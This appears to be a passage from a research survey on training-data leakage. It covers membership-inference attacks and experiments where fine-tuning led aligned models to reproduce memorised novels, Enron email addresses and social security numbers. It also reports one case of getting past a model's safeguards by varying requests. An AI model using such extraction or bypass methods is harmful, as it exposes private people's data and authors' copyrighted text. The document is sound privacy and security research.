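Several earlier studies reported AUCs above 0.7 on pretrained models. Many of them took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, so the two groups also differed in age. New articles mention new people, products and events, so a test can separate the groups by age without detecting membership. Duan and colleagues showed this by replacing the unseen Wikipedia passages with articles created from August 2023 onwards. The reference score's AUC for the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.579 to 0.796, although the model and the training passages were the same.

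Das, Zhang and Tramèr checked this more directly with "blind baselines", which are simple classifiers trained to separate members from non-members using only the text. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* that these classifiers beat the best published attacks on several benchmarks. The classifiers never query the language model, so they can't be measuring what it has memorised, and a high AUC on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence of memorisation.

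Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark that passes this check. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and text quality where possible. A blind classifier based on word counts scored within 0.02 of chance on every source. The matching makes a large difference to some methods' scores. For example, ReCaLL measures how placing text from outside the corpus before a record affects the model's predictions. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.765 to 0.871 for ReCaLL on a benchmark split by date. On Shi and colleagues' matched pretraining data, with other models, its AUC averaged 0.53.

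Mismatched groups can also hide a real signal. When Shi and colleagues deliberately removed the matching for a set of mathematical web pages, the AUC of the raw loss rose by 0.29 and the AUC of the zlib score fell by 0.31. Because a mismatch can shift scores in either direction, no standard correction would fix the result of a badly matched test.

### What stronger attacks achieve

The weak results could have meant that the scores were poor or that there was little to detect. To investigate, Hayes and colleagues ran LiRA at a much larger scale than before. They pretrained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on subsets of a public web corpus. Under ordinary training conditions, with one pass over a dataset of the usual size for the model, the attack beat chance, but its highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model's AUC was 0.553.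 Ten passes over the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 to 0.797.

In October 2026 Shi and colleagues reported results for 18 attacks that need less computation, tested on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best attack had an average AUC of 0.68 across all stages of training, and attacks that need no labelled examples averaged only 0.55 on pretraining data. Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets were easier to detect, and the more effective attacks reached AUCs of around 0.9 on some of these sets. Repetition did not explain this, since some web text that the models had seen more often was harder to detect.

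Banaei and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment on a single exposure. They paired documents by source, length and difficulty, then repeated the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's base training with one document from each pair, chosen at random, inserted into the data. They compared the result with a checkpoint from the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order but without the inserted documents. Across 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, one exposure raised the probability of each token by about 2% on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

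This effect is clear across thousands of documents but too small to identify most of them individually. With the matched checkpoint as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but the test identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. If 0.2% of the candidates were members, fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it flagged would be members. A refined score that allowed for the noise in each document identified 8.8% of members. Scores that used no reference model had AUCs between 0.517 and 0.566, so most of the earlier failures on matched data were due to weak scores as well as weak traces.

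Some records were much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each source and a 1% false-positive rate, the test detected 52% of short posts from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, compared with 5.5% of scientific papers. Repetition also made detection easier. The rate was 79% for papers inserted eight times, although that figure is based on only about 100 pairs. Groups of documents are easier to detect than single ones because the noise averages out. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the inserted documents. The same chance required 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier public checkpoint, which is what an outsider might realistically have.

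These documents entered near the end of the base model's training. Traces of web text from the start of pretraining may be weaker, since Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of an exposure faded as training continued. Documents inserted early in their run retained at most about a fifth of their peak effect at the end.

### Why fine-tuning data is easier to detect

Membership inference works much better on the hospital's discharge summaries than on web pages from the pretraining corpus, partly because the model has seen the summaries more recently and more often. The attacker also has an excellent reference model, because anyone can download for free the open-weight model that the hospital started from, which is the same model without the hospital's data. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after Llama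 2 7B was fine-tuned with LoRA, its losses on fine-tuning examples were clearly separated from its losses on unseen examples.

Most of the change in loss between the two models still has nothing to do with membership. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Pythia model on 10,000 educational texts. The loss fell by an average of 0.393 per token on those texts and by 0.331 on unseen texts of the same kind. The model had mainly learned the subject's vocabulary, and large improvements on a few common terms could outweigh the small difference due to membership. Their attack therefore compares the two models' losses in many short windows of text and counts the windows in which the difference suggests membership, so that no single token can dominate. Across eleven datasets, it found 14.6% of members at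 a 1% false-positive rate, against 5.2% for the best earlier attack.

In *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) look only at the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. They add up the increases in the correct tokens' log-probabilities relative to the base model, and divide by the sum of the decreases. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, this test identified 66.3% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 14.0% at 0.1%. The rates depend heavily on the tuning method. In the earlier example with 1,000 members among a million candidates, the 0.1% setting would give 140 correct accusations and 999 false ones. But an attacker who wants to know about a hospital's patients may have a much shorter list. If one candidate in ten were a member, 94% of the accusations at that setting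 would be correct.

### When membership and extraction disagree

A record can affect a model enough for an attack to detect that the record was in the training set, but not enough to make the model likely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that the LiRA attack ranked as most likely to be in one model's training set, of which 713 were. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each record and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Even the training record that was easiest to extract would have needed more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

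A membership test can also find little evidence of a page whose text is easy to extract. For example, a model may recite a famous speech because thousands of web pages quote it. Removing one of those pages from the corpus would hardly change the model, so LiRA, which measures the effect of one record while the rest of the corpus stays in place, should find little. An extraction test measures only whether the text comes out, whichever copies it came from.

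Fine-tuning could therefore affect the two results differently. If it stops an aligned model from replying like a chat assistant, extraction may rise sharply with little change in the probabilities behind the membership scores. It could also make many pretraining documents slightly easier to distinguish from unseen text without making any of them extractable. Extraction is the more direct danger for a person whose phone number was in the corpus, while membership scores are better for detecting small shifts across many documents.

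### Comparing scores before and after fine-tuning

To test the effect of fine-tuning on pretraining data, a tester needs a fixed set of pretraining members and a matched set of non-members, neither of which overlaps with the fine-tuning data. The tester scores both sets with the model before fine-tuning and again afterwards, using the same raw text. For each document, let the gain be its average log-probability per token after fine-tuning minus the same figure before. Then

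change in the membership signal = average gain of members − average gain of non-members

Suppose the hospital's fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of medical web pages in the pretraining corpus from −2.50 to −2.38, a gain of 0.12, and that of similar unseen pages from −2.53 to −2.42, a gain of 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement comes from learning medical language, and only the remaining 0.01 could come from the pages having been in the corpus.

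Banaei and colleagues saw a similar general improvement. Scientific papers they had never inserted still gained 0.042 per token because the model had trained on other papers, while the effect of membership was 0.023. When they compared 13 uninserted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The non-members must therefore match the members in source and subject. Comparing results from before and after fine-tuning cancels any fixed difference between the groups, but not a difference in how fine-tuning affects them. For example, training on recent clinical notes could improve predictions for new web pages more than for old ones.

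The original model is a good reference for detecting fine-tuning data, which it never saw. But it trained on the pretraining corpus, so subtracting its loss removes much of the trace that a tester looking for pretraining data wants to measure. To calculate how many pretraining members an attacker could identify before and after fine-tuning, the tester needs a reference model that trained on neither dataset. The tester should also reset the threshold on the non-members for each measurement, because otherwise a general fall in loss would look like a rise in detection. Duan and colleagues found suitable reference models hard to obtain, since independently collected web corpora overlap. If the developer has not released the corpus, the hospital can't be sure which pages are members, so here too it may have to try its fine-tuning recipe on a fully open model.

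A wider gap after fine-tuning is evidence that the probability the model assigns to its pretraining text has risen relative to similar unseen text. Extraction tests are then needed to find out whether any text has become extractable. A narrower gap suggests that traces of the pretraining text have faded or become harder to detect with that score, but a few passages could still have become easier to extract.

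An unchanged average is informative only if the test had enough documents to detect a meaningful change, and even then it can hide changes in individual documents. Banaei and colleagues applied the Allen Institute's full alignment training to both their model and the matched checkpoint. Afterward, the average effect of membership on token probabilities was 89% of its original size, while the AUC had fallen from 0.767 to 0.697. The effects for individual pairs before and after training had a correlation of only 0.32, so the strongest traces were often in different documents. Stack Exchange posts became much harder to detect (AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745), and scientific papers became slightly easier (0.718 to 0.737). This was a developer's alignment training on a small model, and a hospital's fine-tuning could have a different effect.

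## Experiments in which fine-tuning brought back books and news articles

An aligned model that will not recite a novel may start to do so after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data contains nothing from that novel. Researchers have reported this for commercial models from OpenAI and Google and for open-weight models from Meta and DeepSeek, but they disagree about how much text the models reproduce. In the experiments that included a base model, the fine-tuned aligned model generally reproduced less text than the base model did.

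### Fine-tuning ChatGPT to continue text

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), Nasr, Rando and colleagues extended the 2023 study of ChatGPT with a fine-tuning experiment. They used OpenAI's public fine-tuning interface to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, the aligned model behind ChatGPT at the time, to continue a text instead of answering it. They then prompted the original and fine-tuned models with short random snippets from Wikipedia and searched the outputs for training text, using the same index and 50-token minimum as before.

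In the most successful version of the experiment, more than 23% of attempts produced training text. Fine-tuning made the model emit such text over 900 times as often. The researchers said their extraction experiments, including those without fine-tuning, cost under $300 in total.

The fine-tuned model could also reconstruct particular documents, including news articles and books. Cooper, a co-author of the study, reproduces results from a 2024 blog post by two other co-authors, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, in which the fine-tuned model completed pieces of *New York Times* articles.

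OpenAI has not published the base model, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning only reversed the alignment training. The fine-tuned model emitted training text roughly 20 times as often as the nearest substitute, the OpenAI model that continues text instead of chatting. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to favour memorised passages as well as to stop chatting, although the two models could differ in other ways.

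These experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024. OpenAI has since blocked the particular prompt that made ChatGPT output training text. Nasr and colleagues expected the fine-tuning method to be harder to block without significant changes to the fine-tuning interface, because the customer supplies the training examples.

### Base and aligned models side by side

Meta publishes both the base and the aligned version of its Llama models, so outsiders can compare the two, which OpenAI's customers cannot do with its models. In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned both versions of Llama 3.1 70B on 500 or 1,000 passages from 43 books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They then prompted the models with 500-token passages from nine other Gutenberg books and compared the next 30 tokens they generated with the original text. Their main score was Jaccard similarity,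 roughly the share of vocabulary that two passages have in common.

Before fine-tuning, the base model had a perfect median score on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and scored above 0.4 on four other books. The aligned model's scores were close to noise on all nine books. Fine-tuning on 500 or more passages raised the aligned model's scores on the same five books, and its score on *Alice* reached about 0.9. The base model's scores barely changed, and if anything fell slightly after the smaller amount of fine-tuning.

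The model's scores on the other four books did not improve. Two were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training data ended, and two were obscure works that may not have been in the data. These four books serve as a negative control, because a model that had only learned to write like an old book should have scored higher on them as well. In a larger test of 32 books, the five added after the training data ended again showed no sign of memorisation, while scores on the rest tended to rise with the number of ratings each book had on the book site Goodreads.

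This control is useful but imperfect. Most of the late additions had few or no ratings, so they differ from *Alice* in fame as well as date. A 30-token comparison is also shorter than the usual minimum, and shared vocabulary is weaker evidence than an exact match. When the researchers had the models write long stretches of each book, the aligned model's similarity scores were highest for the two books it was least likely to have been trained on, which suggests that ordinary fluent prose can produce some similarity.

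Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model with LoRA and then examined which weights had changed. A tiny fraction of the weights, mostly in the model's lower layers, accounted for the change. A small adjustment was evidently enough to make the stored text accessible again.

Other researchers got much less text from similar models. *Retracing the Past* (2025), a study of several extraction methods, includes a fine-tuning attack designed to counteract alignment. On aligned Llama 3 models, this attack produced exact 50-token matches in only about 1% to 1.4% of cases, and in no more than 3% with up to ten mismatched tokens allowed. Changing the fine-tuning data and adding prompts meant to confuse the model raised the exact rate to between 2.8% and 6.0%. With five or ten mismatches allowed, the same combination reached 17% to 19% on the 70-billion-parameter model. Ma and colleagues chose several very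 famous books and gave credit for partial similarity, which probably explains much of the gap.

### Turning plot summaries into novels

The experiments described so far trained a model to continue text, which few customers would do by accident. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used a task that a company might train a legitimate writing assistant to do. They trained models to expand a plot summary into a full passage in the style of a named author, then tested them on summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data. The paper first appeared in March 2026, and the researchers have since revised it.

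The researchers tested 81 copyrighted books by 47 contemporary authors on three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. For 30 of the books, they fine-tuned each model on between 329 and 5,736 passages from other works by the same author. For the other 51 books, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned the models only on novels by Haruki Murakami.

To test a book, they divided it into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one at about half its length. The fine-tuned model then expanded every summary 100 times. A program searched each output for runs of at least five words that also appeared anywhere in the book. Because summaries sometimes quote the book, it removed any part of a match that shared a five-word sequence with the prompt, and discarded what was left if it was shorter than five words. The result is a measure that they call book memorization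 coverage:

coverage = words of the book that lie in at least one remaining match ÷ all words of the book

Coverage combines the matches from every output, so 100 outputs that each matched a different 1% of a book would give 100% coverage. Liu and colleagues also report the longest unbroken match in a single output, to show how much text came out in one piece.

The aligned GPT-4o averaged 7.4% coverage across the 81 books, with no match longer than 26 words. After fine-tuning, the three models averaged 35% on books by the same author and 49% on books by other authors. GPT-4o fine-tuned on Murakami produced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* and 462 of *Twilight*. DeepSeek-V3.1, fine-tuned on Joan Didion's other books, produced 406 words of her *Slouching Towards Bethlehem*.

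The researchers ran the full comparison before and after fine-tuning only on GPT-4o. To save money, they ran just a preliminary experiment on the aligned versions of Gemini and DeepSeek, which they say behaved the same way. The paper therefore measures the increases for those two models from GPT-4o's scores before fine-tuning. Using GPT-4o's baseline is unlikely to account for passages of several hundred words, but it makes the exact size of the increases for Gemini and DeepSeek uncertain.

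### Changing the fine-tuning data

Training on Murakami gave higher coverage of other authors' books than training on those authors' own work did, but the two groups contained different books, and the second included many bestsellers. When the researchers replaced Murakami with a randomly chosen author for five test books, coverage hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of results. Coverage was also much higher for books with more Goodreads ratings. The choice of training author seems to matter far less than how well the model had already memorised the target book.

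They also fine-tuned models on data that raised no copyright concerns and tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Models trained on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, reproduced about as much of Atwood's book as those trained on Murakami's. After training on Murakami, GPT-4o reproduced 72% of the book, with a longest match of 425 words. Models trained on 5,736 machine-written stories, one for each passage in the Murakami data, reproduced far less.

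Fine-tuning on the machine-written stories still had some effect. Cooper gives the resulting coverage as 19.4% for GPT-4o, 28.2% for Gemini and 20.3% for DeepSeek. GPT-4o's coverage roughly tripled from 6.3% before fine-tuning, but its longest match stayed at 18 words. The other two models produced longer matches, of 64 words for Gemini and 90 for DeepSeek.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning data resembling the pretraining corpus reactivates what the model learned from that corpus. The results fit that explanation, but the machine-written stories differ from Woolf both in style and in whether the model had seen them before. A model trained on literary prose may write more like a novelist, which would produce more short matches with any novel. The difference in style is a poor explanation for a 425-word match, because general skill at writing fiction would not let a model reproduce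 that much of another writer's text.

### What the base model could already do

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta has released both base and aligned weights. The base model reached 92% coverage, with passages of up to 2,680 words. The aligned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, depending on the book, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised this to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although all of the fine-tuning data was in English.

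Fine-tuning made the aligned model leak much more, but it did not recover everything the base model had produced. Someone who has the base weights therefore gains little from fine-tuning the aligned model. If a company sells only an aligned model, though, fine-tuning may be the only way for its customers to get close to a base model's behaviour.

### Cooper's objections

In September 2026 Cooper published a detailed critique, partly because people involved in copyright lawsuits wanted to cite the paper's results. Cooper accepts that the longest matches are genuine. The objections concern coverage, the measure the paper used to claim that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book.

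The test counted matches as short as five words, far below the usual minimum of about 37, and it gave a capable model many chances to match common phrases by accident. A model generated 100 outputs for every excerpt, about 100 times the length of the book in total, and a match in any one output marked those words as covered. If a matched phrase occurred six times in the book, all six occurrences counted.

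The prompts may also supply some of the wording. Suppose a novel contains the words "Mara and Tom waited at the old pier", and the summary reads "Mara waits with her brother Tom at the old pier". A model could write the original eight words by rearranging the summary. The program would keep the whole match, because no five-word sequence in it appears in the summary. Cooper also found that the researchers' code included an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and include every detail, which makes such reconstructions more likely. The code for the other two models apparently lacked this instruction.

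A negative control could have measured both effects. Cooper suggests running the entire procedure, including the summaries, on books published after the models' training data ended. The experiment with machine-written stories doesn't do this, because it changes the fine-tuning data but still tests a book the models had probably seen.

In the paper's results, 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model had coverage between 20% and 51% but no match of more than 20 words in one output. GPT-4o, for example, covered 43% of Ali Hazelwood's romance *The Love Hypothesis*, but its longest match was 17 words. Coverage cannot show whether the model had weakly memorised the book or wrote plausible romance prose from a detailed summary.

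Cooper also disputes that the output could replace a purchased book. The matches are fragments scattered through other text, possibly out of order, and someone needs the original book to write the summaries and find the matching pieces. Cooper estimates that generating the outputs for GPT-4o alone cost between $11,500 and $14,400, or about $140 to $180 per book. Fine-tuning added around $300.

The cost is a strong objection to reconstructing whole novels this way, but a weaker one to the risk of long passages appearing. On Cooper's figures, 100 attempts at a single excerpt would cost less than a dollar. A writing assistant's customers could also trigger a passage without trying to extract anything or having a copy of the book, if the plot they described happened to be close enough to a memorised scene.

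### What the added controls settle

The revised paper adds two estimates of how much coverage chance alone produces. For each of the 30 books in the same-author experiment, Liu and colleagues chose three unrelated books. Coverage averaged 0.9% when they compared each book directly with the unrelated ones, and 11.1% when they compared it with outputs that fine-tuned models had written from summaries of an unrelated book.

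The 11.1% is higher than the 7.4% that aligned GPT-4o scored when given summaries of the right books. Fine-tuning on novels therefore seems to increase short matches with novels in general, even without memorised text to find. Using 7.4% as the baseline overstates how much of the later coverage came from memory.

Both estimates are far below the averages of 35% and 49%, so chance overlap between unrelated novels cannot explain most of the coverage. But neither estimate tests Cooper's point about the summaries, because an unrelated book's summary has different characters, places and events and so could not supply the wording of the book under test. The missing control was to give the models summaries of unseen books and compare their outputs with those books.

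The revision also divides the covered words by the length of the longest match that contains them:

| Length of match | Share of covered words, same author | Share of covered words, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

Most of the coverage thus comes from matches shorter than the usual minimum of 37 words. Multiplying the shares by the average coverage gives a rough estimate of what remains under a stricter rule. Matches of at least 50 words covered about 2.7% of the average book by another author and 0.6% of the average book by the same author. With a minimum of 20 words, the figures rise to about 5.7% and 1.2%. A 37-word minimum would give figures between these.

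A few books were far above these averages. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of at least 50 words, and 43.6% of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini reproduced 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*. Even by this much stricter measure, fine-tuned models reproduced a substantial part of these books, although the passages still came from many separate outputs.

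To check whether the summaries were responsible, Liu and colleagues measured how much each one overlapped with its excerpt in wording, names and meaning. They compared these measures with the longest match the model produced from that summary. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, every correlation was between −0.04 and 0.09. Summaries that revealed more of their excerpts did not lead to noticeably longer matches.

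This is good evidence about long matches but weaker evidence about coverage, which consists mainly of short ones. The summaries all came from the same instructions and contained, on average, about 20% of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its proper names. They could have raised the number of five-word matches for nearly every excerpt without affecting which excerpts produced the longest passages.

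Matches from a different excerpt than the one summarised in the prompt are stronger evidence of memorisation, because a summary can hardly supply 20 consecutive words from a scene it doesn't describe. They made up 39.9% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21.1% of Gemini's and 14.3% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt. The unprompted excerpts tended to resemble the prompted ones in meaning, which suggests that a related scene can be enough to bring out memorised text.

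The three models' output also matched largely the same words in the same books, which Liu and colleagues attribute to shared training data. That explanation is plausible for long passages but less convincing for short matches, because all three models received the same summaries and were likely to borrow the same names and phrases from them.

The researchers searched two large web corpora for the 50 longest matches from each book. On average, 61% of these matches had no exact copy in either corpus, and 26% were still missing when the search ignored punctuation and capitalization. All but one of the 81 books appear in at least one of two pirated collections, Books3 and Library Genesis. These findings suggest that the models had trained on complete books, but the evidence is circumstantial because other web pages could contain the missing passages. In either case, the text came from earlier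 training, because the fine-tuning data did not include the test books.

The long matches are therefore sound evidence that fine-tuning can make an aligned model reproduce pretraining text that it would not have produced from the same prompt before fine-tuning. The coverage totals are much less reliable estimates of how much of a book the model has memorised. A total of 40% could include hundreds of long passages or none, so readers need the distribution of match lengths to interpret it.

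### Filters on the output

A provider can also block memorised text after the model has generated it. Liu and colleagues found that Gemini often returned an empty response, with a reference to the book and a notice that it had stopped because of recitation. This happened for *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *The Hunger Games* and *Sapiens*, among others. The filter is part of Google's service and does not depend on the model refusing, so it can still work after a customer's fine-tuning has weakened the alignment training.

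The filter did not catch everything. Gemini produced 1,379 matches of more than 20 words from *Sapiens*, including one of 445 words, while GPT-4o produced 844. From *Fifty Shades of Grey*, Gemini produced only 69 such matches, compared with 716 for GPT-4o. Filters of this kind also offer no protection against someone who has the model's weights.

If fine-tuning makes a model recite more but a filter blocks the additional text, users may see no change. A tester comparing the model before and after fine-tuning should therefore count blocked responses separately. A rise in their number would suggest that the model could leak more if it were moved to a system without the filter.

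### Extraction without fine-tuning, and newer models

The aligned models' low scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment came from prompts that contained a summary. With other prompts, some aligned models recite books without any fine-tuning. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short opening from a book and, if it continued correctly, repeatedly asked it to go on. They counted only long blocks of nearly identical text, a far stricter measure than five-word coverage.

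Ahmed and colleagues recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 by asking directly. They recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only after bypassing its safeguards by trying many variations of the request. The same approach took far more attempts on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and recovered only 4.0% before the model refused to continue.

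This weakens the case that fine-tuning was necessary to extract books from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models Liu and colleagues fine-tuned. The studies used different books and prompts, so they do not show which method would recover more for the same effort. GPT-4.1's result suggests that fine-tuning could make a larger difference for models with more effective refusals, but Liu and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4.1.

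As of late 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell models at least a generation newer than the commercial models tested here, and the rates in these experiments do not directly apply to them. The newer models might leak more if they are larger, since larger models tend to memorise more, but they might leak less if developers have removed more duplicate text from the training data or improved their filters. The Llama results are likely to stay relevant for longer, because anyone who downloaded the weights can keep fine-tuning them, and Meta cannot add a safeguard to those copies.

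## Experiments in which fine-tuning brought back personal details

In several experiments, models gave more correct personal details after fine-tuning. A correct email address may be a good guess, unlike a 400-word match with a novel, which almost certainly comes from memory. But the best-controlled of these experiments found that the increase depended on what the model had seen in earlier training. Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers had deliberately trained on the details first, so it is a poor guide to how many private details an ordinary pretrained model would reveal.

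### Recovering details with 30 real examples

In 2023 *The Janus Interface* was the first paper to argue that fine-tuning could recover personal details a model had apparently forgotten. People had already found prompts that got aligned models to answer questions about private individuals, but the models mostly invented the answers. The researchers suspected that the models had learned the real details in pretraining and that later training had made them hard to retrieve. If so, fine-tuning a model on a few real examples of such details might make it possible to recover the rest.

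They could not check what GPT-2 had seen in pretraining, so they simulated the whole process. They trained GPT-2 on a dataset full of personal details and then on Wikipedia articles, after which it almost never gave a correct detail. Finally, they fine-tuned it on 30 real pairs from the dataset, such as a name and an email address, and asked it about the other people. These are the results for the largest GPT-2, which has about 1.5 billion parameters:

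| Detail requested | Records tested | Correct before fine-tuning | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address, all Enron data | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| Email address, Enron's own domain excluded | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Place linked to a person in a court judgment | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security number | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

The email addresses come from the energy company Enron's internal emails, which US regulators made public. The judgments are from the European Court of Human Rights, and the social security numbers are from the Ai4Privacy dataset.

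### How much of the recovery was guessing

The model probably recovered most of the 35% by following the regular pattern of Enron's addresses. Anyone who knows that John Smith worked at Enron and has seen a few of his colleagues' addresses can make a good guess at his. To account for this, the researchers repeated the test without enron.com addresses, and the result fell to 3.7%. The two figures suggest that over 95% of the addresses recovered in the full test were enron.com addresses.

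Two of their other experiments also suggest that the model was guessing. When all 50 fine-tuning examples were Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the addresses the model gave were Yahoo addresses. In the other experiment, they put real examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. With five examples, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 got 18% of all the Enron addresses right, but excluding the company's own addresses, it never exceeded 0.4%. The corresponding figures for fine-tuning on 20 examples were 32% and 2.1%.

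The 3.7% is still nearly 20 times the rate before fine-tuning, but addresses outside Enron can also be predictable. When Luo and colleagues gave three multilingual models people's names, about 80% of the addresses the models produced correctly were Gmail addresses. For the largest model, the part of these addresses before the @ sign overlapped with the name by 95% on average. When given the text that had preceded the addresses in training, this model produced only three of those it had produced from names, so it was probably constructing most of them. These models had not been fine-tuned, so the results don't measure the effect of fine-tuning.

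The court judgment results have a similar weakness, because a model that has learned to answer with a place will sometimes guess the right country from a name. The social security numbers are better evidence, because a model is very unlikely to guess nine digits from a username. The model gave about 34 correct numbers after fine-tuning, compared with one before.

The researchers had set aside half of each dataset for validation. They could have measured the guessing directly by asking the fine-tuned model about people in that half, whom it had never seen, as a negative control. The paper does not give a recovery rate for those people.

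The simulated forgetting also made recovery easier than it would be in practice. The researchers trained GPT-2 on each dataset until its predictions on the held-out half stopped improving, and then on a Wikipedia collection of about 100 million tokens. In a real web corpus, a private person's address might appear once or twice among trillions of tokens, and far more training would follow. The experiment shows that a model can retain associations it no longer produces, but the percentages don't apply to ordinary pretrained models. The researchers acknowledge that the simulation may have affected their results.

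### GPT-3.5 and Llama 2

The researchers also used two commercial fine-tuning services to test models whose pretraining they had not simulated. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten Enron pairs through OpenAI's interface and asked for 1,000 other addresses. The model gave 69.9% correctly, compared with 65.8% when they fine-tuned it on 100 pairs.

Fine-tuning did more than stop the model from refusing. Prompts designed to get around refusals made the original GPT-3.5 produce an address in 83% of cases, but none was correct. Most were not Enron addresses, so this baseline lacked the most useful clue, the company's domain, which the fine-tuned model had learned. Huang and colleagues found that a simple rule can build many addresses from names once the domain is known. The researchers did not repeat the GPT-3.5 test without company addresses, so the 70% figure could come mostly from guessing and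 is not a reliable estimate of how much GPT-3.5 had memorised.

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, Llama 2 7B produced an address 98% of the time, but none of its Enron addresses were correct. The researchers attribute this to Meta's decision to remove sites with a lot of personal information from the training data, which probably excluded the Enron emails. If they are right, Llama 2 is an accidental negative control, and its failure suggests that GPT-3.5 did remember something. But a model that had learned the usual form of the company's addresses should have guessed a few correctly, so the fine-tuning may not have taught Llama 2 that form.

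After fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 also correctly answered 14.9% of questions about where people in Wikipedia articles lived, and Llama 2 correctly answered 4.8%. Without fine-tuning, neither model got more than 0.8% right. The answers are public facts, and a model can partly guess them from people's names.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own answers

The Janus method requires a few real records from the pretraining corpus. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's own predictions could replace them. They trained each of six models on 3,000 pairs of names and email addresses derived from the Enron emails, and then on Wikipedia text to weaken what it had learned. They had the weakened model generate email addresses for a list of names, kept the 50 answers to which it gave the highest probability, and fine-tuned the model on those with LoRA, without checking whether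 any were correct.

They scored each model on 100 of the original pairs. For comparison, they also fine-tuned on 50 randomly chosen answers from the model and on 50 real pairs. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over three runs.

| Model | Before | Random own answers | Most probable own answers | Real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 23 | 39.0 | 40.3 | 46.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 42 | 53.0 | 63.0 | 66.3 |
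| GPT-2 Large | 55 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 77.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 21 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40 | 50.3 | 53.3 | no matched run |

The gains from the most probable answers ranged from 6 to 21 addresses per 100. Real pairs worked better in all five models with a matched comparison, and much better in OPT-1.3B. Even randomly chosen answers helped, so much of the effect came from practising the task. Giving real examples in the prompt did not help, and lowered GPT-2 Medium's score from 42 to 22 or lower.

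These models had forgotten much less than those in the Janus study. GPT-2 Medium still gave 42 correct addresses before the final fine-tuning, so the experiment mainly shows that fine-tuning can strengthen associations that are already partly accessible.

The model's own answers sometimes included a correct target address, so fine-tuning could have retaught it that address. To rule this out, Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models, using invented names that matched nobody in the original data. None of the addresses the models suggested was a target. GPT-2 Medium still improved from 42 to 57.3 and GPT-2 Large from 55 to 69, so fine-tuning on invented names was enough to improve recall of the targets' addresses.

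### Testing a model that never saw the addresses

The unseen names do not rule out better guessing, because a model could learn from them what a typical address looks like. To test for this, Li and colleagues took the LoRA weights trained on the exposed model and added them, unchanged, to a matched checkpoint of GPT-2 Medium that had never seen the 100 target pairs.

| Correct addresses out of 100 | Before | After |
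|---|---|---|
| Model that had seen the targets | 42 | 63 |
| Model that had not | 13 | 13 |
| Difference | 29 | 50 |

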